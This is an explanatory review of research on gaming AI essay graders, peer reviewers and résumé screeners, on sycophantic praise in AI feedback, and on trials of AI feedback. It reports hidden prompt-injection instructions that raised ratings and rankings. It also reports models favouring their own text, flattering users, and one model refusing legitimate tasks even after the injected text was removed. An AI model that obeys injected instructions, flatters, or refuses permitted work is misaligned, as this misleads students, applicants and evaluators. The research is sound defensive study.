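Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Practising for an essay exam is different, because it usually raises a student's mark by teaching the student to write better essays. Similarly, a job applicant who takes a bookkeeping course and adds it to a résumé is preparing for the job, while one who repeats the word "bookkeeping" in text that only software can read is gaming the screener.

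Whether a change counts as gaming or as better work depends on what the score should measure. Clearer sentences improve an English essay or a research paper, but they should hardly count in a test of teamwork. People can also game a score without bad intentions. An applicant who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a résumé may gain an unearned advantage without knowing that a model will read it.

### Padding and nonsense

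In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords. Commercial essay scorers gave these essays high marks because the scorers measured surface features, such as length and sophisticated vocabulary, that a meaningless essay can have.

Repeating text also raised scores. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) recounts that early systems gave higher scores to essays with repeated paragraphs. In a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi, which used a more modern neural network as the scorer, submitting the same answer twice over still added an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

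Walsh and Ivan then tested a scorer built on GPT-5-series models. The models look for signs of skills such as collaboration in a student's answer about an imaginary situation, and a statistical formula turns those signs into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers in several ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
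| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Longer words and more complex sentences | 3.22 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding no longer raised scores, and the stock sentence raised them only a little. The average of 2.38 for answers to the wrong question is more worrying. The lowest possible score is 1, so these answers kept about two-thirds of their average marks above the minimum, as long as the question tested the same skill. A student could memorise one good answer about teamwork and get some marks for it on almost any question that tests teamwork. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs this test, and they didn't try fluent nonsense like Perelman's.

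*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes a grader called ACTA that graded real answers almost perfectly but wrongly accepted 6%, 19% or 44% of simulated answers designed to trick it, depending on the strategy. The most successful strategy, listing many plausible answers at once, could help a student who half knows the subject. To counter this, the researchers added gaming answers to the grader's training data.

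*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found the opposite with language models that check answers against a reference answer. Answers written to game these models scored lower than ordinary ones in nearly every comparison. But GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the answers, and a student competing for a university place might try harder.

### Hidden instructions

A language model cannot always distinguish the marking instructions from the student's work, because both usually reach it in the same message. A student can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting text in the work that the model may follow as an instruction.

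In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Some of the hidden instructions were just demands for a positive review, and others set out a full framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap only needs to leave a recognisable trace in the review, so it has no need to ask for praise. ICLR's 2026 rules treat hidden instructions as research misconduct.

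*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these instructions work by having 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. The table covers papers that each model had first rated below 8 out of 10. The ranges for Claude show results across three conferences.

| Reviewer | Rating rose | Rating reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 71% |
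| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |

The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude may be mostly noise, since a model can change its rating when it reviews the same paper again. The researchers did not measure how often that happens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025, so newer models were not always safer. In a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash, the manipulation's success depended heavily on how the instruction was worded, so a model that ignores one instruction may follow another.

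*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4.1 marked 100 ninth-grade essays with no protection against prompt injection. Inserting an instruction into the essays raised every mark, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27 and by as much as 16.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added either a line of praise or a direct instruction to one résumé. When all ten applicants were equally good, either addition moved that résumé up by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2, nearly enough to reach the top from the average starting place of 5.5. With GPT-4o mini, praise barely changed the résumé's place, but an instruction moved it up by 2.4 places.

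Baxi and colleagues then gave half the applicants ten years' experience and the other half five. The less experienced applicants would normally rank sixth to tenth, but with DeepSeek a direct instruction moved them up by an average of 6.5 places, putting them at or near the top. The researchers write that weaker candidates could "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which understates the DeepSeek result.

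The advantage shrank as more applicants added such text, and was close to zero once about 80% of them did. Baxi and colleagues take this as a sign that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is common. But much of the decline is arithmetic, and the model could be just as easy to manipulate as before. If $k$ of ten equal applicants cheat, they can't all come first, and the most they can gain on average is $(10-k)/2$ places, which is 4.5 places when one applicant cheats and one place when eight do.

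### How common hidden text is, and how well defences work

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged about 1% for hidden text. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid extra content, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions to a model. Based on the published percentages, about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction.

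The researchers call all of this prompt injection, but some résumés already contained hidden keywords in 2019, when the target was ordinary keyword search. In the dataset that goes back that far, the share of flagged résumés was 0.6 to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The study didn't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

Zhang and colleagues describe 1% as a lower bound, which is a little too confident, because about one in seven of the résumés their detector flagged in a checked sample was a false alarm. The true figure could also be higher than 1%. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed both of their detectors, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%.

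General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on these résumés. Two of them caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés in a test set, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. A third caught 87% but also flagged nearly all the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues did better by looking for text that software can extract but a reader can't see, and their cheaper method costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

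An employer should still have a person check what the detector found before rejecting anyone. Typical false alarms came from decorative text in templates and watermarks left by file converters. If one in seven flags is wrong, about 280 of the 2,030 people flagged in this study had done nothing dishonest.

The newest models may need less protection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) tested 43 hidden instructions that researchers had found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of them, while GPT-5.6 Luna followed eight. The results are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence about graders because the instructions targeted coding agents, and the researchers ran each one only once per model.

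Resistance also had a drawback. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and in six cases it still refused after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A grader that behaved like this would leave some students without a mark. Removing the hidden text stopped every attack in the study. This is a more practical defence for schools and employers, who rarely have a reason to accept text that a reader can't see.

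### Work that a model has written or rewritten

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widespread. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, and chose between them.

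After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Some of this preference could still reflect better writing, because such adjustments capture quality only roughly. But the three models the researchers checked against human judges also chose their own summaries when the judges preferred the human ones.

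Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists with four places for ten résumés. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to get a place than those who wrote their own summaries, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. (The researchers use "more likely" elsewhere for gaps in percentage points, so the relative advantage may be larger.)

An applicant who writes unaided can therefore lose an interview without having done anything wrong, because the shortlist has a fixed length and each place that goes to machine-written text displaces someone else. Applicants who know this have a strong reason to use a model even if they write well. This would disadvantage people who can't afford a good model, don't know that they need one or think that using one is dishonest.

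The advantage doesn't depend entirely on guessing which model the employer uses. Preferences between two models' summaries were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Models may favour familiar text. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text in which a model can easily predict the next words.

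Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the models' preference. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small Llama models and taking a majority vote cut the original figures to 30 for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The vote may reduce self-preference partly by adding randomness. The small models had little preference for their own text, possibly because they chose almost at random. Two voters choosing at random would outvote the main model a quarter of the time, which alone would cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 points to 41. It would also halve the margin by which the main model favours the better résumé. The study did not test whether the vote still picks good candidates, so an employer would need to check this.

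Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models, but there are signs of the same preference in education. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that, compared with human experts, models gave higher scores to feedback they had written themselves and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants.

### Rewriting research papers

Baumann and colleagues, who oppose automated peer review, also tested what they call paper laundering. They gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the text of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI review of each, and had the models rewrite the papers without human checking. This cost about 25 cents a paper. Ratings from three AI reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

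Baumann and colleagues dispute that the rewritten papers deserved higher ratings for being easier to read. They say that most of the changes were stylistic, and that the more substantial ones were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. An invented interpretation makes a paper worse, so a reviewer that raises the paper's rating has failed at a basic part of reviewing.

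Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which changes in writing affect AI reviewers' ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers, with instructions to preserve the methods and findings. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the writing in one direction, and five models reviewed the rewritten papers. These are the average changes in rating.

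| Aspect of the writing | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about what is new | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancy vocabulary, which had helped Perelman's nonsense essays, made almost no difference to ratings. Confident framing raised them, but caution about novelty or scope lowered them by a larger amount. This is a bad incentive for science, because a careful author who claims only what the experiments support could get a lower rating than a less careful one with the same results.

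When the models changed all six aspects the study covered at once, Opus 4.8's rewrites gained an average of 0.38 points, but GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. That is far less than Baumann and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. The instruction to preserve the science may explain the difference, since it left the models less room to invent. The two studies also used different reviewers.

Li, Wang and colleagues then gave the models stricter review instructions, telling them to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the models were no harder to game. Opus's combined rewrites gained 0.46 points under the strict instructions, compared with 0.29 under the standard ones.

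An author who rewrites a paper after a poor AI review may overestimate how much the rewriting helped. Low first ratings tended to rise after rewriting, and high ones tended to fall. Some of that would happen if a model reviewed the same paper twice, because a very low rating is often partly bad luck. Low ratings tended to rise even after rewrites designed to make the papers less persuasive.

The same data provide a partial test of self-preference in newer models. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 raised its ratings by 0.09 for Opus's combined rewrites and lowered them by 0.01 for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 raised its ratings by 0.19 for the rewrites by Opus, which comes from the same developer, and lowered them by 0.14 for GPT-5.5's. Both models favoured Opus's rewrites, and Opus may be better at this kind of rewriting. In this test, GPT-5.5 did not show the strong preference for its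 own text that Xu and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

### One grader for everyone

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are easier to game than a panel of people, because a trick that works on one person usually fails on another. Suppose a phrase adds two points with one human reviewer in ten and nothing with the others. An author who uses it with randomly chosen reviewers gains 0.2 points on average. If a conference uses a single model and the phrase works on that model, every author who uses it gains two points.

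Authors can more easily find tricks that raise their scores when the reviewer is a public AI model, because they can test as many drafts as they like on it before submitting. They can't do this with anonymous human reviewers. Once someone finds a trick, others can copy it until the conference changes the model.

People game human markers too. Baumann and colleagues mention collusion rings, in which reviewers agree to favour each other's papers. Human markers also share some weaknesses, so a panel of them is less varied than the argument assumes. If raters of American school essays reward length itself, for instance, a student can gain by padding an essay, whoever rates it. Human marking is therefore a low standard to compare AI against, but AI marking is still easier to game on a large scale. A collusion ring has to recruit members and keep them quiet, while a rewrite costs an author 25 cents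 and needs nobody's cooperation.

A school system that learns of a trick can update a shared grader for everyone overnight, which is much faster than retraining thousands of teachers. This advantage helps only if someone is looking for gaming, because testing the grader on honest work won't reveal it.

Using several models from different developers would also make gaming harder. Models tend to make the same mistakes when marking ordinary work, but the tricks that work on them differ a lot. The hidden instruction that worked on most of the low-rated papers with Gemini 3 Flash rarely worked with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5's rewrites raised some reviewers' ratings but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's. So Baumann and colleagues' claim that one strategy works across models is too strong. An employer could make gaming harder still by keeping its choice of models secret, but honest applicants would then find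 it harder to learn how the employer had judged them.

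## Measurements of unearned praise

A model can give students kinder comments than their work deserves even when they haven't tried to game it. Sycophantic praise is praise beyond what the quality of the work and the person's expected ability warrant. It differs from a lenient score, because a model can mark an essay too low and still call it insightful. It also differs from agreement, because a model can tell a student that an argument is wrong but brilliant.

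*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared models' marks and comments with teachers' on 3,041 coursework answers by computer science students at a Spanish university. DeepSeek-V3.2's marks were on average 0.55 points lower than the teachers' on a ten-point scale, but 83.5% of its comments contained praise, compared with 63.7% of the teachers'.

Most research on sycophancy measures agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on factual questions after they read a user's opinion. When the user wrote "we think" before a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested tutoring conversations in which a student defends a misconception, for example by citing class notes or pleading not to be told it is wrong. GPT-5.2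 yielded more often to these kinds of appeals than to misplaced jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often yielded to the jargon. Neither study measured whether the models also praised the user.

### How training can reward approval

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict which one they will choose. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that flatter them, the assistant will learn to flatter.

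*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether AI feedback changes with what users say about a text. Five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The researchers then repeated each request with one added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the poem". Comments on the same text became more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

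Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

That analysis did not separate deserved from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, drew this distinction in three collections of human preferences. In the collection Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was a little smaller in the second collection and almost zero in the third.

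The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which is reasonable. There were exceptions, such as mistaken moral claims in one collection, where the gap was 23 points. People therefore probably do favor some unearned approval, but the common explanation that they simply like flattery is too broad.

Developers can also use a language model in place of human judges, and its rubric may reward approval by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 rubrics for the opposite values. Models trained on the first set agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite set. The researchers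 had picked values they expected to produce this effect, so the three-point gap shows that the mechanism works but does not measure how much it matters in commercial models.

Sometimes a model praises weak work because a teacher or company asked it to be positive. Marie's anthropology professor asked ChatGPT for "really nice feedback". The makers of StudyLabs, an exam practice platform, told GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language".

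### Observed praise minus warranted praise

Counting compliments can't show whether a student earned them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a measure that compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants.

A language model first reads the reply sentence by sentence. It labels each compliment as praise for the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The observed praise of type $t$ in reply $r$ is the sum of these intensities:

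$$P_t(r)=\sum_{i:\,t_i=t} m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the intensity of compliment $i$ and $t_i$ is its type.

The warranted praise depends on how far the contribution exceeds expectations. Let $V$ be its quality and $E$ the person's expected ability, both from 0 to 1. Then

$$W_t=\alpha_t\,\sigma\big(\beta_{t0}+\beta_{t\Delta}(V-E)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes warranted praise rise with performance but stops it from growing without limit. Only praise above the warranted amount counts towards the final score:

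$$\text{score}=\sum_t \lambda_t \max(0,\;P_t-W_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the weight for each type of praise. The researchers fitted the parameters to replies that two of them had labelled as containing appropriate or excessive praise.

Suppose a student gives an answer of quality 0.5, and the reply contains two compliments on the answer, with intensities of 0.5 and 0.6. Observed praise is then 1.1. For illustration, let $\alpha=3.2$, $\beta_0=-1.3$, $\beta_\Delta=4.2$ and $\lambda=0.3$, which are close to the fitted values. If the student's expected ability is 0.8, warranted praise is

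$$3.2\,\sigma(-1.3-4.2\times0.3)\approx 0.23$$

The excess is 0.87, and the score is about 0.26. If the student's expected ability is only 0.2, warranted praise rises to about 1.57, so the same compliments on the same answer score 0.

Judging praise against a person's estimated ability makes sense for a five-year-old who solves a sum that an engineer would find trivial, but it also means that a lot of praise can count as earned when expectations are low. Tan and colleagues found that models praised the same essay more when the prompt described the student as Black or learning-disabled. If the estimate of ability contains the same stereotype, the formula will count some of that extra praise as deserved.

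Expected ability is also hard to estimate. GPT-5.4 predicted that a maths professor would score 72% on economics questions when given a one-line description of the person, but 22% when it had to infer the person's background from a conversation.

### How often the praise was excessive

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested four models on 13,200 combinations of an invented user and a message. The users ranged from a five-year-old to a professor. They answered school maths, chemistry and economics questions, gave moral arguments, or presented meaningless statements they considered profound. In half the cases, the user added "What do you think?"

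| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, no question added | Excessive, "What do you think?" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The overall rate of excessive praise should be the average of the last two columns. This holds for three of the models, but the average for GPT-5.4 is about 11%, not the listed 15.1%. At least one of its figures is probably wrong, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 or Claude flattered users more. The rates also depend on the mix of messages, and few people ask a chatbot to praise nonsense.

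The rate of excessive praise depended more on the type of task than on the model. Claude's praise was excessive in 41.9% of replies to moral arguments, 1.3% of replies about economics and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. For moral arguments, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. A correct answer to a chemistry question scores 1 for quality, so it can't fall below expectations, while a moral argument usually gets only part of the credit. But the researchers' own labels showed a similar gap for GPT-5.4, with excessive praise in 49.6% of replies to moral arguments and at most 2.8% in any subject with checkable answers. The gap was smaller for Claude, whose rates were 29.6% for moral arguments and 17.0% for school maths.

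Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models most often overpraised the user's work, typically by calling an ordinary idea insightful or nuanced. This could be a problem for essay feedback, since an essay is more like a moral argument than a chemistry question. However, the users in the study were chatting about their own answers and ideas, not submitting student essays for marking, and the models had no rubric to apply.

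The researchers also report that praise responds too weakly to merit. From the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, warranted praise, as calculated by a formula, rose nearly 200-fold, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose about fourfold. The 200-fold figure means little, because the test's labels, "appropriate" and "excessive", don't measure how much praise excellent work deserves. The test therefore couldn't detect whether the formula set that amount far too high.

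### Disagreement about what counts as excessive

Agreement between the two researchers who labelled the replies was 0.742 on Cohen's kappa, the simpler measure on which QWK is based. Two American school educators, who received a definition of praise but no training in the method, agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the researchers at an average of only 0.454.

An agreement of 0.454 means that if an educator and a researcher each called 18% of replies excessive, which is about the rate the researchers found, they would disagree about roughly one reply in six. The researcher would accept as appropriate almost half of the replies that the educator found excessive. People therefore share some sense of what "excessive" means, but much of their judgment depends on their own norms. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the parameters so that others could refit them to different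 norms.

The formula still matched human judgments better than asking GPT-5.4 whether a reply was sycophantic. Given one reply that the educators considered excessive and one that they didn't, the formula ranked the excessive one higher 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4. Adding up the praise without accounting for context was right 76% of the time, so context helps, but less than the theory might suggest.

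Even this modest check with outsiders is unusual. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier measurements, found that none of the studies had tested how people perceive sycophancy. The educators were observers, though, and a student who receives a compliment may take it differently.

### Comments on real student work

The Spanish coursework gives more direct evidence about teaching. The three models that Zhao and colleagues studied included praise in 47 to 57% of their comments on answers that teachers had given 0 to 2 out of 10. Teachers included praise in 22.6% of theirs. The models' comments were also less than half as long as the teachers' on average, so praise left less room to explain mistakes. Teachers pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments on these weak answers, and the models in only 5 to 7%.

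Zhao and colleagues identified praise by searching for phrases such as "you cover" and "correctly", so a comment that noted the one correct point in a poor answer would count as praise, even though it might be fair. The study also didn't adjust for expected ability, so it can't show how much of the praise was unearned. The failure to mention misconceptions is a more serious finding than the praise, because students can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

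Praise was also common in other studies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports that every model it tested included praise in all 35 pieces of feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines the comments that GPT-4 gave through StudyLabs on a statistics mock exam in Munich. Of the 276 comments analysed in detail, 68% contained personal praise such as "Well done!", but such praise made up only 3% of the text. Students with full marks received it far more often than students with no marks, so the praise did depend on the quality of the answer, even though GPT-4's instructions called for positive language throughout.

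Models sometimes praise less than teachers do, so they can fail by giving good work too little praise as well as by giving poor work too much. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, give the example of a paragraph about the interests a student shares with a twin. The teacher praised its "great details" and then asked what they added up to. Comments from Llama, Mistral and Gemini models contained only suggestions for improvement. None of the six models in the study adapted its comments to students' performance the way teachers did.

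### Effects on learning

Psychologists have found that the effect of praise depends on what it is for. In the research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, Mueller and Dweck (1998) found that praising children's intelligence can undermine their motivation and performance, whereas praising their effort is associated with greater persistence. Kamins and Dweck (1999) linked praise for the person to a sense of self-worth that depends on success. A 2018 study by Reavis and others found that even calling adults "hard workers" had negative effects after they failed, perhaps because the phrase also labels the person.

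These experiments mostly compare different kinds of praise rather than deserved praise with undeserved praise. They are also an imperfect guide to the effects of language models' praise, because models mainly overpraise the work, not the person. A student who is told that a weak argument is "nuanced" may see no reason to revise it, but none of the studies of models' praise described here measured whether that happens.

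*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a small experiment on how a chatbot's agreement affects learning, in which 24 students used chatbots to find faults in machine-learning models. Their understanding improved less, and they followed bad advice more often, with a highly agreeable chatbot than with a more corrective one. The result suggests that uncritical feedback can hold learners back, although the experiment varied agreement rather than praise specifically.

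Praise can increase motivation and persistence, and a student who gives up after harsh comments won't benefit from their accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that strong correction can backfire, citing a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi that found feedback sometimes harms performance. They reply that a tutor should be "kind-but-correct", meaning that it can soften its tone as long as the correction stays clear.

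Checking both what comments explain and how much they praise is a better standard for schools than a limit on compliments. A warm comment that clearly explains the main error is more useful than a cool one that misses it, yet the warm comment could score worse on the formula for excess praise.

### Attempts to reduce it

Adding "What do you think?" to the prompt raised the rate of excessive praise for all four models in the June study, possibly because models respond to the question as if it were a request for reassurance. Asking explicitly for criticism might reduce excessive praise, but it could also remove deserved praise. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave AI reviewers of research papers stricter instructions, ratings fell but rewritten papers still gained an advantage.

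The 2023 experiments suggest that students would get less flattering comments if they hid that the work was their own, at least from the models of that time. This is unlikely to be enough, because Zhao and colleagues' models often praised very poor work even though they saw only the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer. Pretending to dislike the work doesn't help either, because it makes the comments more negative whatever the work's quality.

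Schools could also keep information about the student out of the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. They measured agreement, so the effect on praise may differ. However, a model without information about a student can't judge what would be a real achievement for that student.

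Developers can change the training signal. Sharma and colleagues told a preference model that the user wanted truthful answers, then used it to choose the best of several candidate answers. The chosen answers were more truthful than those the ordinary preference model picked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing preference data so that agreement earns less reward when the user is wrong, but did not train a model this way.

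None of these studies tested whether a remedy reduces praise for poor student work while keeping it for good work. A school could run a simple test by generating comments on weak and strong essays with two prompts. Teachers who don't know which prompt produced each comment could then judge whether the student had earned the praise and whether the comment identified the essay's main problem.

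## Randomised trials of AI feedback and AI interviews

Studies of agreement between AI and human marks don't show what changes when a school, employer or conference starts using the AI. A student who ignores the marks gains nothing from them, even if they match an examiner's perfectly. A mediocre model might still help a lot if it prompts a tired teacher to look at an essay again. Feedback is similarly hard to judge, because a teacher who checks that a comment is accurate and fairly worded still doesn't know whether it will make the student a better writer.

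A randomised trial measures that change, because the groups differ only by luck at the start and any later difference too big for luck is the system's effect. To compare effects across studies, researchers often use Cohen's $d$:

$$d=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{system}}-\bar Y_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is each group's average outcome and $s$ is the outcome's standard deviation. A $d$ of 0.5 means the average person with the system did as well as someone at about the 69th percentile of the comparison group.

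A trial's result depends on what the comparison group gets, since it is much easier for an AI system to do better than no feedback than to do better than a good teacher. Researchers also have to count everyone they assigned to the system, including those who ignored it. If they count only the people who used it, the groups are no longer comparable, because keen people are more likely to use it.

### Advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

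The main trial in peer review tested an AI system that advised human reviewers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 for the system to check. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system, built on the 2024 model Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private comments, which the reviewer could ignore. The system was given the paper and the text of the review but not the reviewer's scores, and it was instructed not to suggest new criticisms.

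One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed to a table in the paper that seemed to answer the question, and the reviewer revised it to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% excludes about 3,500 reviews that were selected for comments but got none, mostly because the system flagged nothing to improve. With those included, at least 22.4% of the selected group revised, so the system led to at least 13 extra revisions per hundred reviews. Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the system's nearly 70,000 suggestions.

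Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample was favourable because Thakkar and colleagues drew it from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Reviewers who revised after getting comments also added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length sways people who judge reviews.

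The effects across everyone selected were much smaller. Selected reviews grew by 14 words more than control reviews. Authors' replies to them were 6% longer, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement, which is reasonable, though longer exchanges aren't always better.

The trial didn't detect any change in decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. If the three groups of papers were equal in size, as the design intended, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. ICLR didn't use the comments in its decisions, so any effect had to come through better reviews and discussion.

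The acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether AI advice improves decisions, because a conference could choose much better papers while accepting the same share. A better test would repeat the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees judged the same papers, and measure whether committees agree more when their reviewers get AI advice.

### Better drafts and better writing

A student who follows every comment will usually hand in a better draft, but may learn nothing that helps with the next essay. To find out whether the student has learned anything, researchers have to test them later on a new task, without help. Several recent trials did some version of this and found that the gains in drafts mostly didn't carry over.

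*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice to teaching assistants in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants. For each rubric item, the system judged whether the essay met it and drafted a comment, which the assistant could adopt, edit or dismiss. Assistants in the comparison group had the same rubric and bank of past comments, but no AI suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, then swapped the conditions for the second assignment, so a few gifted assistants can't explain the result.

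Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote revised drafts that scored about 5 percentage points higher, which Lu and colleagues report as $d = 0.50$. The published averages suggest a smaller effect of just under 0.4, which is the difference in improvement (23 points with AI and 17 without) divided by the spread of the improvements. Students in the AI condition also got 286 words of feedback per essay instead of 157, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra feedback. The assistants spent as long on grading as before.

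A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If that procedure applied a rubric item wrongly, students could get bad advice and then higher scores for following it. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments, which is some evidence that the scores are valid, but marks from a person who didn't know which feedback each student had received would be more convincing.

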